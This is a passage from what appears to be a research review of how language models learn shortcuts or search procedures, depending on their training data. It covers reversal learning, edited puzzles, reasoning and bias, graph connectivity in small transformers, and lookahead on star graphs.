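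These results are good evidence for the ecological prediction that models will fail on easy problems when a regularity changes, because McCoy and colleagues chose the regularity for reasons that didn't depend on the results. They also fit the idea of misleading resemblance, since the sentence about the apocalypse is fluent English that begins much like the right answer. The error rates don't measure how often models fail in ordinary use, because the researchers chose tasks that would push the models into unlikely text. But a rough idea of the training data was enough to find the weak points, which would help an adversary.

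The same researchers then tested o1-preview, an early OpenAI model trained to reason before answering (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2024, *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*). It did far better on rare tasks. For example, when making acronyms, it was 100% accurate with the first letters of words and 99.9% accurate with the second letters. But its accuracy at decoding ciphers still ranged from 47% for the least likely answers to 92% for the most likely.

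Some of the old weakness appeared only in harder tests or in how much the model reasoned. In a harder sorting test, where every word in a list began with "i", o1-preview was more accurate at alphabetical order than at reverse order. It also used many more tokens to make acronyms from second letters than from first letters, although its accuracy was almost the same. This suggests that deliberation can make up for a task's unfamiliarity but requires more computation. However, o1-preview had also had new training on reasoning problems, so we can't tell from this comparison how much of the difference came from deliberation and how much from training.

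### Networks trained in different environments

Jagadish and colleagues avoided the problem of unknown training data by making their own. They had a language model write three kinds of small decision tasks, about 7,000 of each, and trained a separate network on each kind. In the first kind, the attributes of the options came in order of importance. In the second, a higher value on any attribute pointed to a better option. The third had neither constraint.

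The researchers then measured how unequally each network weighted the attributes, using the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when all the weights are equal. It was 0.34 for the network trained on ranked attributes, 0.07 for the one trained on attributes that all pointed the same way, and 0.18 for the third. Take-the-best always agrees with the weighted sum when the weights are 4, 2 and 1, which have a coefficient of 0.29. The weights 4, 3 and 2 have a coefficient of 0.15. So the first network leaned towards relying on one attribute, while the second came close to counting them all equally.

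The environment determined which rule the network learned, which is the first thing ecological rationality requires. This doesn't show how the network trained on ranked attributes would perform where all the attributes mattered equally.

In another experiment, which comes closer to testing that, they trained a network to learn the relationship between two quantities from examples. About 75% of the relationships in its training data were straight lines, and most of the lines sloped upwards. On new problems, the network's average squared error was 0.53 for upward lines and 0.93 for downward ones. A downward line is the mirror image of an upward one, so the difference comes from what was common in training. People also find upward lines easier to learn.

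*Comparative reversal learning reveals rigid adaptation in LLMs under non-stationary uncertainty* (Wang, Ward and Zhang, 2026) changed the regularity during the task. A model chose between two planets 250 times, winning or losing 100 coins each time. At first, choosing one planet won 80% of the time and choosing the other won 20%. Later the odds became equal or reversed without warning, and they kept changing.

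GPT-5.2 and Gemini-3-Flash switched planets after only 21–24% of losses, while people in the comparison data switched after about half. After a reversal, these models kept choosing the previously better planet for an average of 7 to 11 turns, against about 3 for people. DeepSeek-V3.2 was much more rigid, switching after fewer than 4% of losses. Total scores may not show these differences. When the changes came in random order, Gemini averaged 136 wins, almost the same as the human average of 137.

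Ignoring a single loss is sensible in a stable world, where even the better planet loses one time in five. Wang and colleagues did not measure how stable the training data were, so concluding that the models learned their rule in a stable world would be the kind of after-the-fact explanation that the objection warns about. The models also had to answer with a single letter, so the experiment doesn't test whether deliberation would have helped.

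In *ONE SIZE FITS NONE*, Ross and Lo (2026) found something close to a one-cue rule in investment advice. They made up 1,000 clients, varying facts such as age, income and savings independently, and asked four GPT models to build each client a portfolio from 20 products. They then fitted simple statistical models to the answers to find which facts had determined them. In most GPT models, the client's stated tolerance for risk accounted for 57–88% of the predictive weight. GPT-5.4 weighted the facts more evenly.

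Giving a model more information doesn't necessarily make it use more of what it already has. When the models were required to search the web first, GPT-4o's dependence on a few facts fell by 65% for cash and savings but rose by 16% for shares.

Ross and Lo argue that suitable advice must depend on several facts about a client, whatever the ideal portfolio is. Gigerenzer would presumably want to know how well the one-cue portfolios perform, but the study has no correct answers to score them against. Among real clients, risk tolerance probably correlates with age and wealth, so a rule that uses only stated tolerance partly accounts for the other two. The study's invented clients lacked these correlations, which may have put the rule at a disadvantage. The study therefore shows that the models use a shortcut, but not whether the shortcut fails.

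### Familiar problems with new answers

Edited puzzles test the case where the two accounts agree. *PHANTOM RECALL* (2025) describes 149 variants of 25 classic logic puzzles that keep the familiar form but change the answer. The best of the 11 models tested were almost perfect on the originals but much worse on the variants, where they often gave the original puzzle's solution. Prompting the models to think in a structured way helped, but they still did worse on the variants than on the originals.

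*Frontier LLMs Still Struggle with Simple Reasoning Tasks* (2025) went further by making the puzzles trivial. People edited well-known puzzles to remove the hard part, then checked whether large models still gave the old answer. If the models got the new version right, the editors tried again. This shows that people can use trial and error to find trivial puzzles that models get wrong, but the failure rate is uninformative because the editors selected for failures.

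*MedEinst* (Chen, Zhu et al., 2026) tested the same effect in medicine with 5,383 pairs of cases. The researchers made the second case in each pair by replacing the few details in the first that distinguished the patient's disease from a similar one, so the correct diagnosis changed but most of the description stayed the same. Four physicians examined 1,500 of the pairs and judged 96% of those sound.

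GPT-5 got 54% of the original cases right. On the edited versions of those cases, it kept the old diagnosis 52% of the time, switched to the new correct one 29% of the time, and named some other disease in the rest. Nearly three quarters of its errors on these edited cases were therefore what resemblance predicts, although the old and new diagnoses were similar enough that some confusion was likely anyway. Gemini 2.5 Pro kept the old diagnosis 61% of the time.

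Chen and colleagues also tried both kinds of repair on a smaller model, Qwen3-32B. On its own, the model kept the old diagnosis 43% of the time. This fell to 38% when it had to list the evidence for and against each candidate disease and look for expected symptoms that were absent. It fell further, to 34%, when the model had access to lessons and worked cases from a separate training set.

### How much deliberation corrects

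The evidence on deliberation is mixed. In *Mind the (DH) Gap!*, Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik (2026) gave 20 language models and 360 people choices between gambles and compared their choices with those of an ideal agent that always picks the gamble with the higher average payoff. Among the leading commercial models, the choices of those trained for reasoning correlated with the ideal agent's at 0.86 to 1, while the correlations for conversational models stayed below 0.5. The conversational models often changed their choice when the researchers swapped the order of the gambles or described gains as losses, but the reasoning models rarely did.

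This result seems to fit dual-process theories, which predict that deliberation helps, but another comparison by Ge and colleagues points to a change in training, which is the ecological remedy. Among open models from the same family, the versions trained for mathematical reasoning fell in the reasoning group, while their ordinary counterparts fell in the conversational group. Asking for more reasoning had a less consistent effect. Models typically came closer to the ideal agent when they gave a one-sentence explanation than when they gave none, but a mathematical explanation brought no further improvement.

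Kraishan (2026) varied the amount of deliberation directly in *The Long Road to the Same Answer*. Seven models made 30 workplace decisions, each in two versions that differed only in a detail that shouldn't affect the decision, such as an irrelevant number. Across 12,350 responses, reasoning models were no less biased than matched models without reasoning, and longer reasoning did not reliably reduce bias.

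The study included only five decisions for each type of bias, and most of the reasoning was short. GPT-5.1 used fewer than 120 tokens on average, however many Kraishan allowed. So the study doesn't rule out a benefit from much longer deliberation.

The two studies may be compatible. A model can calculate the average payoff of a gamble, and training in mathematics is likely to help with that. Many workplace decisions involve nothing comparable to calculate, so a model can reason at length and still have no basis for discarding the irrelevant number. If this is right, deliberation should help a planner most when it includes a definite test of the answer, such as checking each move of a plan.

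Kraishan's results also complicate predicting a model's errors from human biases. All seven models showed anchoring in the same direction as people, but describing outcomes as gains or losses moved their choices in the opposite direction. A tester who used Tversky and Kahneman's findings as a checklist would have found the anchoring but might have missed the reversal.

Training may explain some of these differences. *Behavioral Economics of AI* (Bini, Cong and colleagues, 2026) tested models from 2023 and 2024 and found that larger and newer models gave more rational answers about probabilities and forecasts, but more human-like, less rational answers about preferences, such as how to weigh losses. The paper suggests that training on human feedback may have taught the models human preferences, but it did not test this. Telling the models to act as a rational investor helped only modestly.

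*CogBias* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested three older models and found that instructions against bias made their choices depend much less on the order of the options. But similar instructions slightly reduced accuracy on problems involving judgement, including anchoring.

Huang and colleagues also looked for the biases inside two of the networks. They trained a simple classifier on each network's internal activity, and it identified with 97.8% accuracy whether a prompt had encouraged or discouraged a mental shortcut. On its own, this is weak evidence of an internal representation of bias, because the two kinds of prompt used different words and the classifier might have picked up the wording. But when the researchers shifted the internal activity away from the "encouraged" pattern, the share of biased answers fell by 26–32%, which suggests that the pattern affects the choice. In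 one of the networks, Qwen, correcting judgement biases also lowered scores on other tests by up to 19 percentage points.

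## How training data decide between a shortcut and a search procedure

Researchers who generate a small network's training problems themselves can change the method and see whether the network learns a different rule.

Much of this work uses *graph connectivity*. A graph is a set of nodes, some pairs of which are joined by an edge. In its simplest version, the task is to decide whether a path of edges leads from one node to another. This is a very simple form of planning, in which nodes are states, edges are actions, and a path is a plan. For example, the 73 arrangements of four blocks form a graph with an edge for each legal move. Breadth-first search always gives the correct answer on a finite graph, so a planner can solve the task without guessing.

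### Random graphs and two chains

In *Transformers Provably Learn Algorithmic Solutions for Graph Connectivity*, Ye, Fu and colleagues (2026) trained small transformers, the type of network behind most language models, on random 20-node graphs in which each possible edge had an 8% chance of being present. The networks had two layers. They took in the whole graph at once and predicted whether each pair of nodes was connected by a path, without writing out any steps. They saw a billion graphs, each only once. There are more than 10⁵⁷ possible graphs of this size, so memorising the answers would have helped them little.

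The networks were almost perfect on new random graphs. The researchers then tested them on two separate chains of ten nodes, and on two separate cliques of ten nodes (in a clique, every node shares an edge with every other). Accuracy fell to nearly zero on both.

This measure counts the whole graph as a failure if one of the 190 pairs is wrong, so the networks may still have got many of the pairs right. But two cliques are about as easy as the task gets, since every connected pair shares an edge, and a network that had learned a general procedure would have solved them easily. Adding layers and tuning the training settings did not help.

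### What two layers can compute

To check whether two layers are too few, Ye and colleagues analysed a simplified transformer in which each layer stores its output next to the earlier results instead of adding it to them. They proved that such a network with *L* layers can solve every graph whose *diameter*, the greatest shortest-path distance between any two connected nodes, is at most 3^*L*. Two layers can therefore handle a diameter of 9, which is the diameter of a ten-node chain.

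Repeated matrix multiplication achieves this. In a graph made up of two three-node chains, 1–2–3 and 4–5–6, the adjacency matrix *A* has a 1 wherever two nodes share an edge, 1s on the diagonal, and 0s elsewhere. The block for the first chain has rows (1,1,0), (1,1,1) and (0,1,1). The block for the second chain is identical, and every entry linking the two chains is 0.

Squaring the matrix turns the rows of the first block into (2,2,1), (2,3,2) and (1,2,2). Cubing it gives (4,5,3), (5,7,5) and (3,5,4). Each entry of *A*ᵏ counts the *k*-step walks between two nodes, where staying put counts as a step. Nodes 1 and 3 share no edge, so their entry in *A* is 0, but their entry in *A*² is 1 because one two-step walk connects them, through node 2. The entries linking the two chains stay at 0 in every power because no walk crosses between them.

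Each layer of the simplified network multiplies three copies of its input. It uses two copies to score how relevant each node is to every other node, and the third to combine information according to those scores. If each copy covers walks of up to length n, the product covers walks of up to length 3n. The reach therefore grows from 1 to 3 after one layer and to 9 after two.

The limit is also exact, at least for networks without negative weights, because every such network fails on some graph with a diameter of 3^*L* + 1. In experiments that allowed negative weights, two-layer networks were more than 99% accurate on pairs up to 9 steps apart, and three-layer networks on pairs up to 27 steps apart, but both were unreliable beyond those distances.

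### Judging nodes by their degree

The networks that failed on the chains had enough layers to solve them, but they had learned to rely on the *degree* of each node, which is the number of edges it has. Degree is a good clue to connectivity in the random training graphs. On average, about four of the 20 nodes have no edges and so connect to nothing, while nodes with several edges usually belong to the same large group. A network that predicts that two high-degree nodes are connected is therefore often right.

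This clue is useless on the two small chains. The table compares it with the matrix powers. Each node's link to itself counts toward its degree, so the end nodes have degree 2 and the middle nodes have degree 3.

| Pair | Entry in *A* | Entry in *A*² | Entry in *A*³ | Product of degrees | Connected? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 1 | 2 | 5 | 6 | Yes |
| 1 and 3 | 0 | 1 | 3 | 4 | Yes |
| 1 and 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 4 | No |
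| 1 and 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 6 | No |
| 2 and 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 9 | No |

Node 3 is in the same chain as node 1 and node 4 is not, but both have degree 2, so a rule that uses only degrees must give the same answer for the pairs (1, 3) and (1, 4). Nodes 2 and 5 have the highest product of degrees, yet they are not connected. A rule based on degrees can get at most nine of the 15 possible pairs right, the same score as answering "no" every time. In two cliques of equal size, all nodes have the same degree, so a degree rule must give the same answer for every pair.

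### Why problems that are too hard reward guessing

Ye and colleagues proved that if a layer has no negative weights and treats all nodes alike whatever their labels, its weights split into two parts. One part, which they call the algorithmic channel, combines information only between nodes with a neighbour in common, and so computes powers of the adjacency matrix. The other, the heuristic channel, adds up information from all the nodes and sends the total to every node, which produces products of degrees. Networks trained from random weights without either restriction came close to this form.

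Early in training, both channels grow because both help with easy pairs. In a one-layer network, this phase took about 200 of the 10,000 training steps. (*The Depth Ceiling* (2026) describes a similar start on a related task, where small transformers first learned to pick any neighbouring node.) After that, the mix of training graphs determines which channel dominates.

Disconnected graphs weaken the heuristic channel during training because it gives positive scores to pairs of nodes in disconnected parts of the graph. It makes no such errors on connected graphs, where the right answer is always "yes", but it adds little if the graph is small enough for the algorithmic channel to solve. Larger connected graphs strengthen it. For example, a one-layer network can reach only three steps, and the ends of a five-node chain are four steps apart, so the algorithmic channel gives them a score of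 0 when the answer is "yes". Training can reduce this error only by strengthening the heuristic channel. If enough training graphs are like this, the network comes to depend on node degrees, even on graphs that it could have solved properly.

### Repairing the network by removing problems

This explanation suggests removing the graphs that are too hard from the training data. Ye and colleagues trained one-layer networks only on graphs with a diameter of at most 3. The algorithmic channel's share of the weights, measured by their squared size, rose to nearly 100%. They also retrained the ordinary two-layer transformers on 20-node random graphs with a diameter of at most 9. The retrained networks could solve the two ten-node chains and did better on the two cliques.

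One-layer networks still solved the chains perfectly when training included a few overly hard graphs, as long as the algorithmic channel's share stayed above roughly 90%. Limiting the training graphs to a diameter of 3, the most the network could handle, worked best. A limit of 2 removed too many graphs, and the network solved chains only up to the length it had seen. With a limit of 4, it struggled to learn the procedure at all.

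This may be why adding layers didn't help in the first experiment. A three-layer network can handle a diameter of 27, but no graph with 20 nodes has a diameter above 19, so all the training graphs fall below the maximum diameter it can handle.

These experiments are good evidence for the ecological account. They go further than the work of Jagadish and colleagues because changing the training data altered both the rule and its success on unfamiliar graphs. The repaired network also illustrates the worry that an adversary can always look for another regularity. Its procedure relies on graphs having a diameter of at most 9, so it should fail on a chain of 11 nodes.

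### Training problems that heuristics can't solve

Saparov, Pawar and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Struggle to Learn to Search*, had earlier tried to design training problems on which heuristics would be useless. The problems used graphs with one-way edges and no loops. Given a start and a goal, the network had to output the next node on a path between them. The researchers measured difficulty by *lookahead*, the number of steps a planner must examine before choosing. If the right path has five steps and the longest wrong branch has three, the lookahead is 3, because every wrong branch has ended by then.

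The study compared three sources of training problems. The "naive" source placed edges at random, so most problems had a lookahead of only 1 or 2. The "star" source used chains radiating from a central starting node, a layout with a well-known shortcut. The "balanced" source made every lookahead equally common and arranged the graphs so that simple heuristics would not help.

A separate six-layer network was trained on 883 million examples from each source. The network trained on naive problems had low accuracy even at a lookahead of 5, which occurred in its training data, but rarely. The network trained on stars did reasonably well on balanced problems but less well on naive ones. The network trained on balanced problems was almost perfect on all three types.

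Hard problems helped here but did harm in the experiments of Ye and colleagues. The results are compatible because six layers were enough to solve even the hardest balanced problems, which had a lookahead of 20. Saparov and colleagues altered the successful networks' internal connections one at a time and traced which changes affected the answer. They found an algorithm they call *path-merging*, in which the network stores, for each node, a set of nodes that can be reached from it. If node 3 is in the set for node 1, and node 5 is in the set for node 3, the next layer can add node 5 to the set for node 1. The distance covered can double with each layer, so three layers are enough to link the two ends of a nine-node chain. They did not find this algorithm when they analyzed an untrained network in the same way.

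This is a real search procedure, but its range was limited. A network trained on lookaheads of up to 12 could also handle 13 and 14, but no higher. It often merged smaller sets than it could have, and training did not favor larger merges because the network had more than enough layers to solve the training problems without them.

Larger graphs were also harder to learn from. Saparov and colleagues trained 14 eight-layer networks at each graph size, and as the graphs grew, the chance that a network mastered even its training problems fell close to zero. On graphs of up to 31 nodes, making the network bigger did not reliably reduce the training it needed. Letting the network write out its search one step at a time reduced the number of layers it needed, but large graphs remained difficult.

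### A rule that needs no search

A network can also answer connectivity questions perfectly without searching. In *Transformers Can Learn Connectivity in Some Graphs but Not Others*, Roy and Saparov (2025) trained each network on a single graph, without listing the graph's edges in the input. The network learned from examples of which nodes could reach which others, and was then tested on pairs left out of training.

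One family of graphs was a grid with one-way edges, for example right and up. The coordinates of two nodes are enough to tell whether a path exists, because neither coordinate can decrease along the way. There is a path from (1,2) to (3,4), but none from (1,4) to (3,2). Networks were almost perfect on a two-dimensional grid of 100 nodes, but grids with more dimensions were harder. On 100 nodes split into ten separate chains, accuracy on new pairs was only about 80%, and larger networks did no better.

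Two coordinates per node are enough to describe separate chains, though one is not. For example, the nodes of one chain can have the coordinates (0,0), (1,1) and (2,2), and those of another (3,−3), (4,−2) and (5,−1). The same test then works, because moving between the chains always lowers one coordinate. This pattern extends to any number of chains. Roy and Saparov suggest that separate chains are hard because no simple set of coordinates describes them, but a simple rule exists and the networks failed to find it.

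The amount of data may be a better explanation. A 10-by-10 grid contains 2,925 connected pairs, but ten chains of ten nodes contain only 450. With ten chains, accuracy rose from about 60% on a graph with 50 nodes and 100 connected pairs to close to 100% on one with 200 nodes and 1,900 connected pairs. Roy and Saparov also found that enlarging the graph helped more than enlarging the network. This is consistent with the earlier finding that large graphs are harder to learn from, because here a larger graph supplied more examples about a fixed set of edges.

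### Leaving out the easy problems

The networks described so far learned from correct answers. In *reinforcement learning*, a network instead makes its own attempts and gets a reward when they succeed. *Outcome-Based RL Provably Leads Transformers to Reason* (Ran-Milo, Alexander and colleagues, 2026) studies a network trained this way. The network starts somewhere on one of two chains and names nodes one at a time until it reaches an end. It gets a reward only if this is the end of the chain it started on.

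A one-layer network can provably learn to follow a chain step by step if some training problems start near its end. If none do, the network's behaviour barely changes until it has trained for a time that grows exponentially with the length of the chain.

To see why, imagine a walker that moves forward correctly but has a 10% chance at each step of jumping somewhere random, after which it is equally likely to finish on either chain. If training reduces this chance to 9%, the walker's success rate from two steps away rises from 90.5% to 91.4%, which is a usable signal. From 100 steps away, it rises from 50.001% to 50.004%, which is almost impossible to detect.

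Ran-Milo and colleagues found the same pattern in Qwen2.5-3B, a language model with about three billion parameters, on arithmetic problems where each variable depends on others. After training only on the hardest level, level 15, the model solved 52.9% of new problems at that level. After training on an even mix of levels 1 to 15, it solved 96.2%. It still solved 91.6% when training included no problems above level 10. However, training only on very simple problems also failed.

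Leaving easy problems out of the training data can also create a gap in a network that otherwise performs well. In *How a Simple Puzzle Reveals the Jagged Edge of AI's Abilities*, Bhatia (2026) trained a small language model on a million solutions to the 15 puzzle, in which a player slides numbered tiles into order. All the solutions started from random boards and came from one hand-written teacher program. The model then solved 99.9% of new random boards, and in 2,996 of 3,000 tests it made exactly the teacher's moves. But it failed on a board one move from solved, and on an already solved board it made a few moves and then tried an illegal one. It assigned its first wrong moves a probability of over 97%.

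Only about one random board in three million is within 20 moves of the solution, so the training set probably had no easy starting boards. But every training solution passes through a board one move from the end. The model could finish from there when it had made all the earlier moves itself, but not when the puzzle began there. This suggests that its choice of move depended on how far along the solution it was, as well as on the position of the tiles. That dependence does no harm on well-scrambled boards, and neither the model's success rate nor its confidence gave any sign of it.

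### Learning search from a narrow set of examples

Training data don't have to be varied to teach a search procedure. In *Transformers Provably Learn Graph Search*, Ma and Sojoudi (2026) trained a two-layer network to imitate a written-out *depth-first search* on a single small graph, relabelled in many ways. A depth-first search follows one branch until it runs out of new nodes, then backs up and tries another. On a finite graph, this search is complete, meaning that it finds the goal whenever the goal can be reached.

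One component of the trained network gives a high score to neighbours the network hasn't visited, and another gives a lower score to the node it came from. The network therefore backtracks only when it has no unvisited neighbours. Ma and Sojoudi proved that this works on unseen graphs, and tested it on 64,325 positions from 300 random graphs.

The training graph still affected how much training the network needed. In some test positions, the current node had an edge leading back to the previous node, which never happens in the training graph. The network needed about 500 times as much training to get all of these positions right as it needed for the others. Ma and Sojoudi had also fixed the first layer and parts of the second by hand, so their network had less to learn than the networks of Saparov and colleagues, which struggled to learn depth-first search on large graphs.

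In *Agentic Transformers Provably Learn to Search via Reinforcement Learning*, Yang, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained a network that learned depth-first search without seeing any examples of it. The network explored a hidden tree and got a reward only for finding the goal. After training on trees one and two levels deep, it could search deeper ones. When some branches were more likely to contain the goal and later rewards were worth less, the network learned to try those branches first.

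A planner can combine a complete search with a rule of thumb, learned from the training data, for which branch to try first. Suppose three branches contain the goal with probabilities of 70%, 20% and 10%. Trying them in that order takes 1.4 attempts on average. If the probabilities are later reversed, the same order takes 2.6 attempts on average but still always finds the goal. If the planner only ever tried the first branch, its success rate would fall from 70% to 10%.

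### From tiny networks to large ones

The exact threshold found by Ye and colleagues probably doesn't apply to large language models. By their formula, a network with 20 layers could handle a diameter of about 3.5 billion, more than any realistic planning problem would require. But their networks used all their capacity for one graph, which they received as a ready-made matrix. A language model has to extract the problem from text, using weights that also serve many other tasks, and its practical limits may be far lower.

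The broader principle, that training needs problems the correct procedure can solve and the shortcut can't, seems more likely to carry over. The result with Qwen2.5-3B is the most direct evidence that the mix of easy and hard problems matters in a model trained on ordinary text. But that model is small by current standards, and the experiment covered only one kind of arithmetic problem.

Saparov and colleagues expected that larger transformers would still not learn to search through standard training, though they allowed that much larger models or a different training method might succeed. Since then, Corrêa and colleagues have found that some language models rival the best hand-written planners. The models' success shows that the results on small networks were a poor guide to what large models would achieve. It doesn't overturn those results, because these language models can write long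 chains of thought and their developers train them partly by reinforcement learning.

This evidence doesn't settle whether large models use a shortcut or a search procedure. Ma and Sojoudi observe that large models appear to search approximately, guided by heuristics. Even the one-layer networks of Ye and colleagues learned a mixture of shortcut and search when trained on unrestricted data. If large models also mix the two, finding a shortcut on one set of problems doesn't rule out search on another.

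## How many steps a model can look ahead without writing them down

Saparov and colleagues trained networks on balanced problems, which ranged evenly from easy to hard, and these networks could look as many as 20 steps ahead in a single forward pass. The range of difficulty let them learn to search further ahead gradually. Researchers often use *star graphs* to test how far ahead a model can look without such a range.

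A star graph has a start node at the centre and several branches of equal length leading away from it. The planner receives the start node, a target at the end of one branch, and a shuffled list of the edges. It must output the path from the start to the target or, in some experiments, only the first node after the start. In *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction*, Bachmann and Nagarajan (2024) designed the task as a minimal test of lookahead. Bohnet and colleagues have since used a version of it to restate Blocksworld problems.

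Only the first move is a choice, because every later node has one way onward. The branches look alike from the centre. Their first nodes all have the same number of edges, so the degree rule that misled the networks of Ye and colleagues would not help. With *d* branches, a planner that doesn't connect the target to the start can only guess, and will be right 1/*d* of the time.

### The Clever Hans shortcut

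*The Mystery of the Pathological Path-Star Task for Language Models* (Frydenlund, 2024) gives an example with three branches: 4→9→1→3, 4→8→2→7 and 4→5→10→6. The target is 7, so the correct path is 4→8→2→7.

Language models normally learn by predicting each token from the correct tokens before it. In this example, training asks for three predictions after the start node:

| Node to predict | Path so far | What is enough to get it right |
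|---|---|---|
| 8 | 4 | Trace back from the target: 2 leads to 7, and 8 leads to 2 |
| 2 | 4, 8 | Find the edge that begins with 8 and copy its other end |
| 7 | 4, 8, 2 | Find the edge that begins with 2 and copy its other end |

The model can make two of the three predictions just by copying. Bachmann and Nagarajan call this the *Clever Hans cheat*, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic by tapping its hoof but was responding to its trainer's involuntary cues.

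The model can't get the 8 by copying, because three edges begin with 4. It could in principle have learned how a whole branch fits together from the later nodes, but once it can predict those by copying, only the first node is left to learn from. Learning from that node alone is hard, because a half-right method doesn't improve the prediction. Tracing back from 7 to 2, for example, doesn't help the model choose between 9, 8 and 5 unless it also makes the next lookup. If a model had to find the right operation for each of four lookups, with ten candidates each time, only one of the 10,000 combinations would work.

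So the model guesses the first node and follows that branch. In the example, it reaches the target a third of the time and otherwise gives a legal path to the wrong node. The shortcut relies on the previous node being correct, which is always true in training but not when the model has to use its own guess.

Bachmann and Nagarajan found this pattern in transformers and in Mamba, a different type of network. The models learned 200,000 training examples perfectly, yet mostly did no better than guessing on new graphs of the same shape. When given a random neighbour of the start node as the first step, the models nearly always followed that branch to its end, whether or not it led to the target.

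The failure on the star graph differs from a more familiar criticism of language models, that small errors add up. A model with a 1% chance of error on each token has an 87% chance of making at least one error in 200 tokens. That argument assumes the model has learned to predict each token well and only occasionally gets one wrong. On the star graph, the model never learns to predict the first move, which is the one token that matters.

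Two changes to training support this explanation. When the models output the path backwards, from target to start, they learned it easily, because each node has only one possible predecessor in that direction. The researchers also hid the correct earlier nodes during training so that the models could not copy from them. Most models then failed to learn even the training examples, but on some of the easier graphs, models solved new problems too.

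However, removing the shortcut is not enough for a model to learn to look ahead. Frydenlund trained small transformers to output only the first node, which leaves nothing to copy, and every run still failed. The shortcut is harmful because it uses up the training signal from the later nodes, and a model trained only on the first node never receives that signal either.

How the graph is written also matters. Frydenlund kept the edges of each branch together and in order, and shuffled only the branches. All 11 training runs then succeeded with two branches, but only one of the 11 succeeded with five. When the question also came before the graph, every run succeeded with up to five branches. Much of the difficulty therefore comes from piecing a branch together from scattered edges.

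### Three, five and seven steps

*The Depth Ceiling*, from April 2026, measures how this difficulty grows with the length of the branches. It counts the steps from start to target, so the example above has three. The models had to output only the first node, without written reasoning. The study leaves out two-step graphs because a model can solve them with a single lookup, by naming the node next to the target.

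The researchers trained each model on graphs of a single length, so it couldn't learn short branches first and work up to longer ones. They first trained an eight-layer transformer with 1.6 million parameters on 100,000 examples.

The network learned in two stages. It first learned to name any neighbour of the start, which brought its accuracy up to the guessing rate. Then its accuracy either jumped to nearly 100% or stayed where it was while the network memorised the training graphs. The jump occurred on three-step graphs with two to five branches but never on four-step graphs, even with up to 32 layers. With ten branches, the network did not complete even the first stage.

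The same pattern appeared in large language models fine-tuned (trained further) on the task. The researchers could not fine-tune GPT-5.4, so they tested it with its hidden reasoning switched off, both with and without three solved examples in the prompt.

| Model | Preparation | Longest branch solved above the guessing rate |
|---|---|---|
| Small transformer | Trained from scratch | 3 steps |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Fine-tuned | 3 steps |
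| Qwen2.5-32B and Qwen3-8B | Fine-tuned | 4 steps |
| Qwen3-32B and GPT-4o | Fine-tuned | 5 steps |
| GPT-5.4 | No examples | 5 steps |
| GPT-5.4 | Three examples in the prompt | 7 steps |

The large models did much better than the small one on graphs with many branches, but only slightly better on graphs with long branches. Graph size doesn't explain this, because GPT-4o mastered three-step graphs with ten branches (31 nodes) but failed on six-step graphs with two branches (13 nodes).

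These ceilings are the depths beyond which a model does not do detectably better than chance with any number of branches, so a model may be unreliable well below its ceiling. On six-step graphs with five branches, GPT-5.4 was right about 69% of the time with examples in the prompt, compared with 20% for guessing. With ten branches, it was right about 42% of the time.

On five-step graphs, the fine-tuned models' success varied oddly with the number of branches. Qwen3-32B was nearly perfect with four or five branches but was guessing with two, three or ten, while GPT-4o mastered every number except four. Their successes show that five steps were not simply too many for these networks. The gaps suggest that finding the method depends partly on luck in training. More attempts might let the models look ahead somewhat further, as might more data, since GPT-4o had only 100 training examples for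 each type of graph.

### Finding a method and carrying it out

Models could apply their method to longer branches than the ones they could learn it from. After training only on five-step graphs, Qwen3-32B did better than guessing on graphs of up to eight steps, but models trained directly on six-, seven- or eight-step graphs never did better than guessing. So a model may fail on long branches because it never learned the method in training, even though it could have carried it out.

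The errors on longer branches fit this explanation. Models often picked the correct branch but named a node too far along it. In the three-branch example, they would answer 2 instead of 8. Such answers made up 95% of Qwen2.5-7B's errors. The model appears to have traced the path back from the target and stopped too soon. Such errors can push a model's accuracy below the guessing rate, because a guesser at least names a neighbour of the start. They made up a smaller share of the larger models' errors, perhaps because those models had learned several methods at once.

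In another test, the researchers trained models to write out the nodes from the target back to the start before answering. After only about 20 training updates, the Qwen models solved 20-step graphs almost perfectly. This training gave the models both room to write and a demonstration of the right method. To separate the two effects, the researchers took the small transformer after it had learned to write out its steps and gradually removed the steps from its training answers. With two branches, it ended up solving six-step graphs without writing anything, twice its earlier limit, so the demonstration helped even when the model could no longer write. With three or more branches, it got no further than three steps.

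These results also reconcile two earlier findings that seemed to conflict. Bachmann and Nagarajan reported complete failure, but their shortest branches had four steps, one more than a small transformer can learn from graphs of a single length. Saparov and colleagues reported success at much greater depths, but they trained on a mixture of depths. Tracing back a fourth step repeats the operation used for the first three, so a network that has learned short branches needs to add only one repetition at a time. Ran-Milo and colleagues found that easy problems give the same benefit in reinforcement learning.

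Ordinary text also mixes easy and hard problems, so training on a single depth is a harsher test than a large model normally faces. The ceilings of three and five steps are therefore limited evidence about large models in general. The GPT-5.4 result is more informative because the model had only its normal training and three examples to draw on.

### Predicting more than one node

Changing the training objective can also get a small network past the guessing stage. In *multi-token prediction*, a model learns to predict several future tokens at once instead of only the next one, with a separate output for each. It can still generate its answer one token at a time.

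Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *How Transformers Learn to Plan via Multi-Token Prediction*, compared next-token and multi-token prediction on star graphs with two branches of four steps. With half a million training examples, a model trained to predict just one extra token solved every new graph, while one trained only to predict the next token stayed at 50%, the guessing rate.

Their analysis of a two-layer network shows how this can happen. Suppose the input lists the edges 3→7, 6→0, 7→2 and 3→6, followed by the target, 0, and then the start, 3. The correct first step is to node 6. In the first layer, each position copies the number just before it, so the final position, which holds the start node, copies the target, 0. In the edge 6→0, the position that holds 0 copies 6. In the second layer, the final position finds the matching 0 in the edge 6→0 and outputs the 6 stored there.

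The extra prediction teaches the first layer to look one place back. In this example, the model has to predict both the next node, 6, and the one after it, 0. The 0 always appears just before the start node in the question, so looking one place back gets the extra prediction right immediately. Next-token training pushes the first layer away from that place, because the correct next node, 6, is never there.

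Huang and colleagues proved this only for branches of two steps, in a simplified network whose layers learned one after the other. *The Depth Ceiling* excludes such short branches because they need only one lookup. The proof therefore explains how a network can learn to start from the target, but not how it learns to repeat the lookup. But Huang and colleagues saw the same attention pattern in an ordinary eight-layer transformer on longer branches.

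Multi-token prediction also makes the Clever Hans shortcut less useful, since the model can't copy from a node it hasn't seen yet. To check whether this was the only benefit, the researchers built a task where the path branches at every step, so copying never works. On this task, next-token training improved steadily with more data and larger models, but multi-token prediction still did better in most settings.

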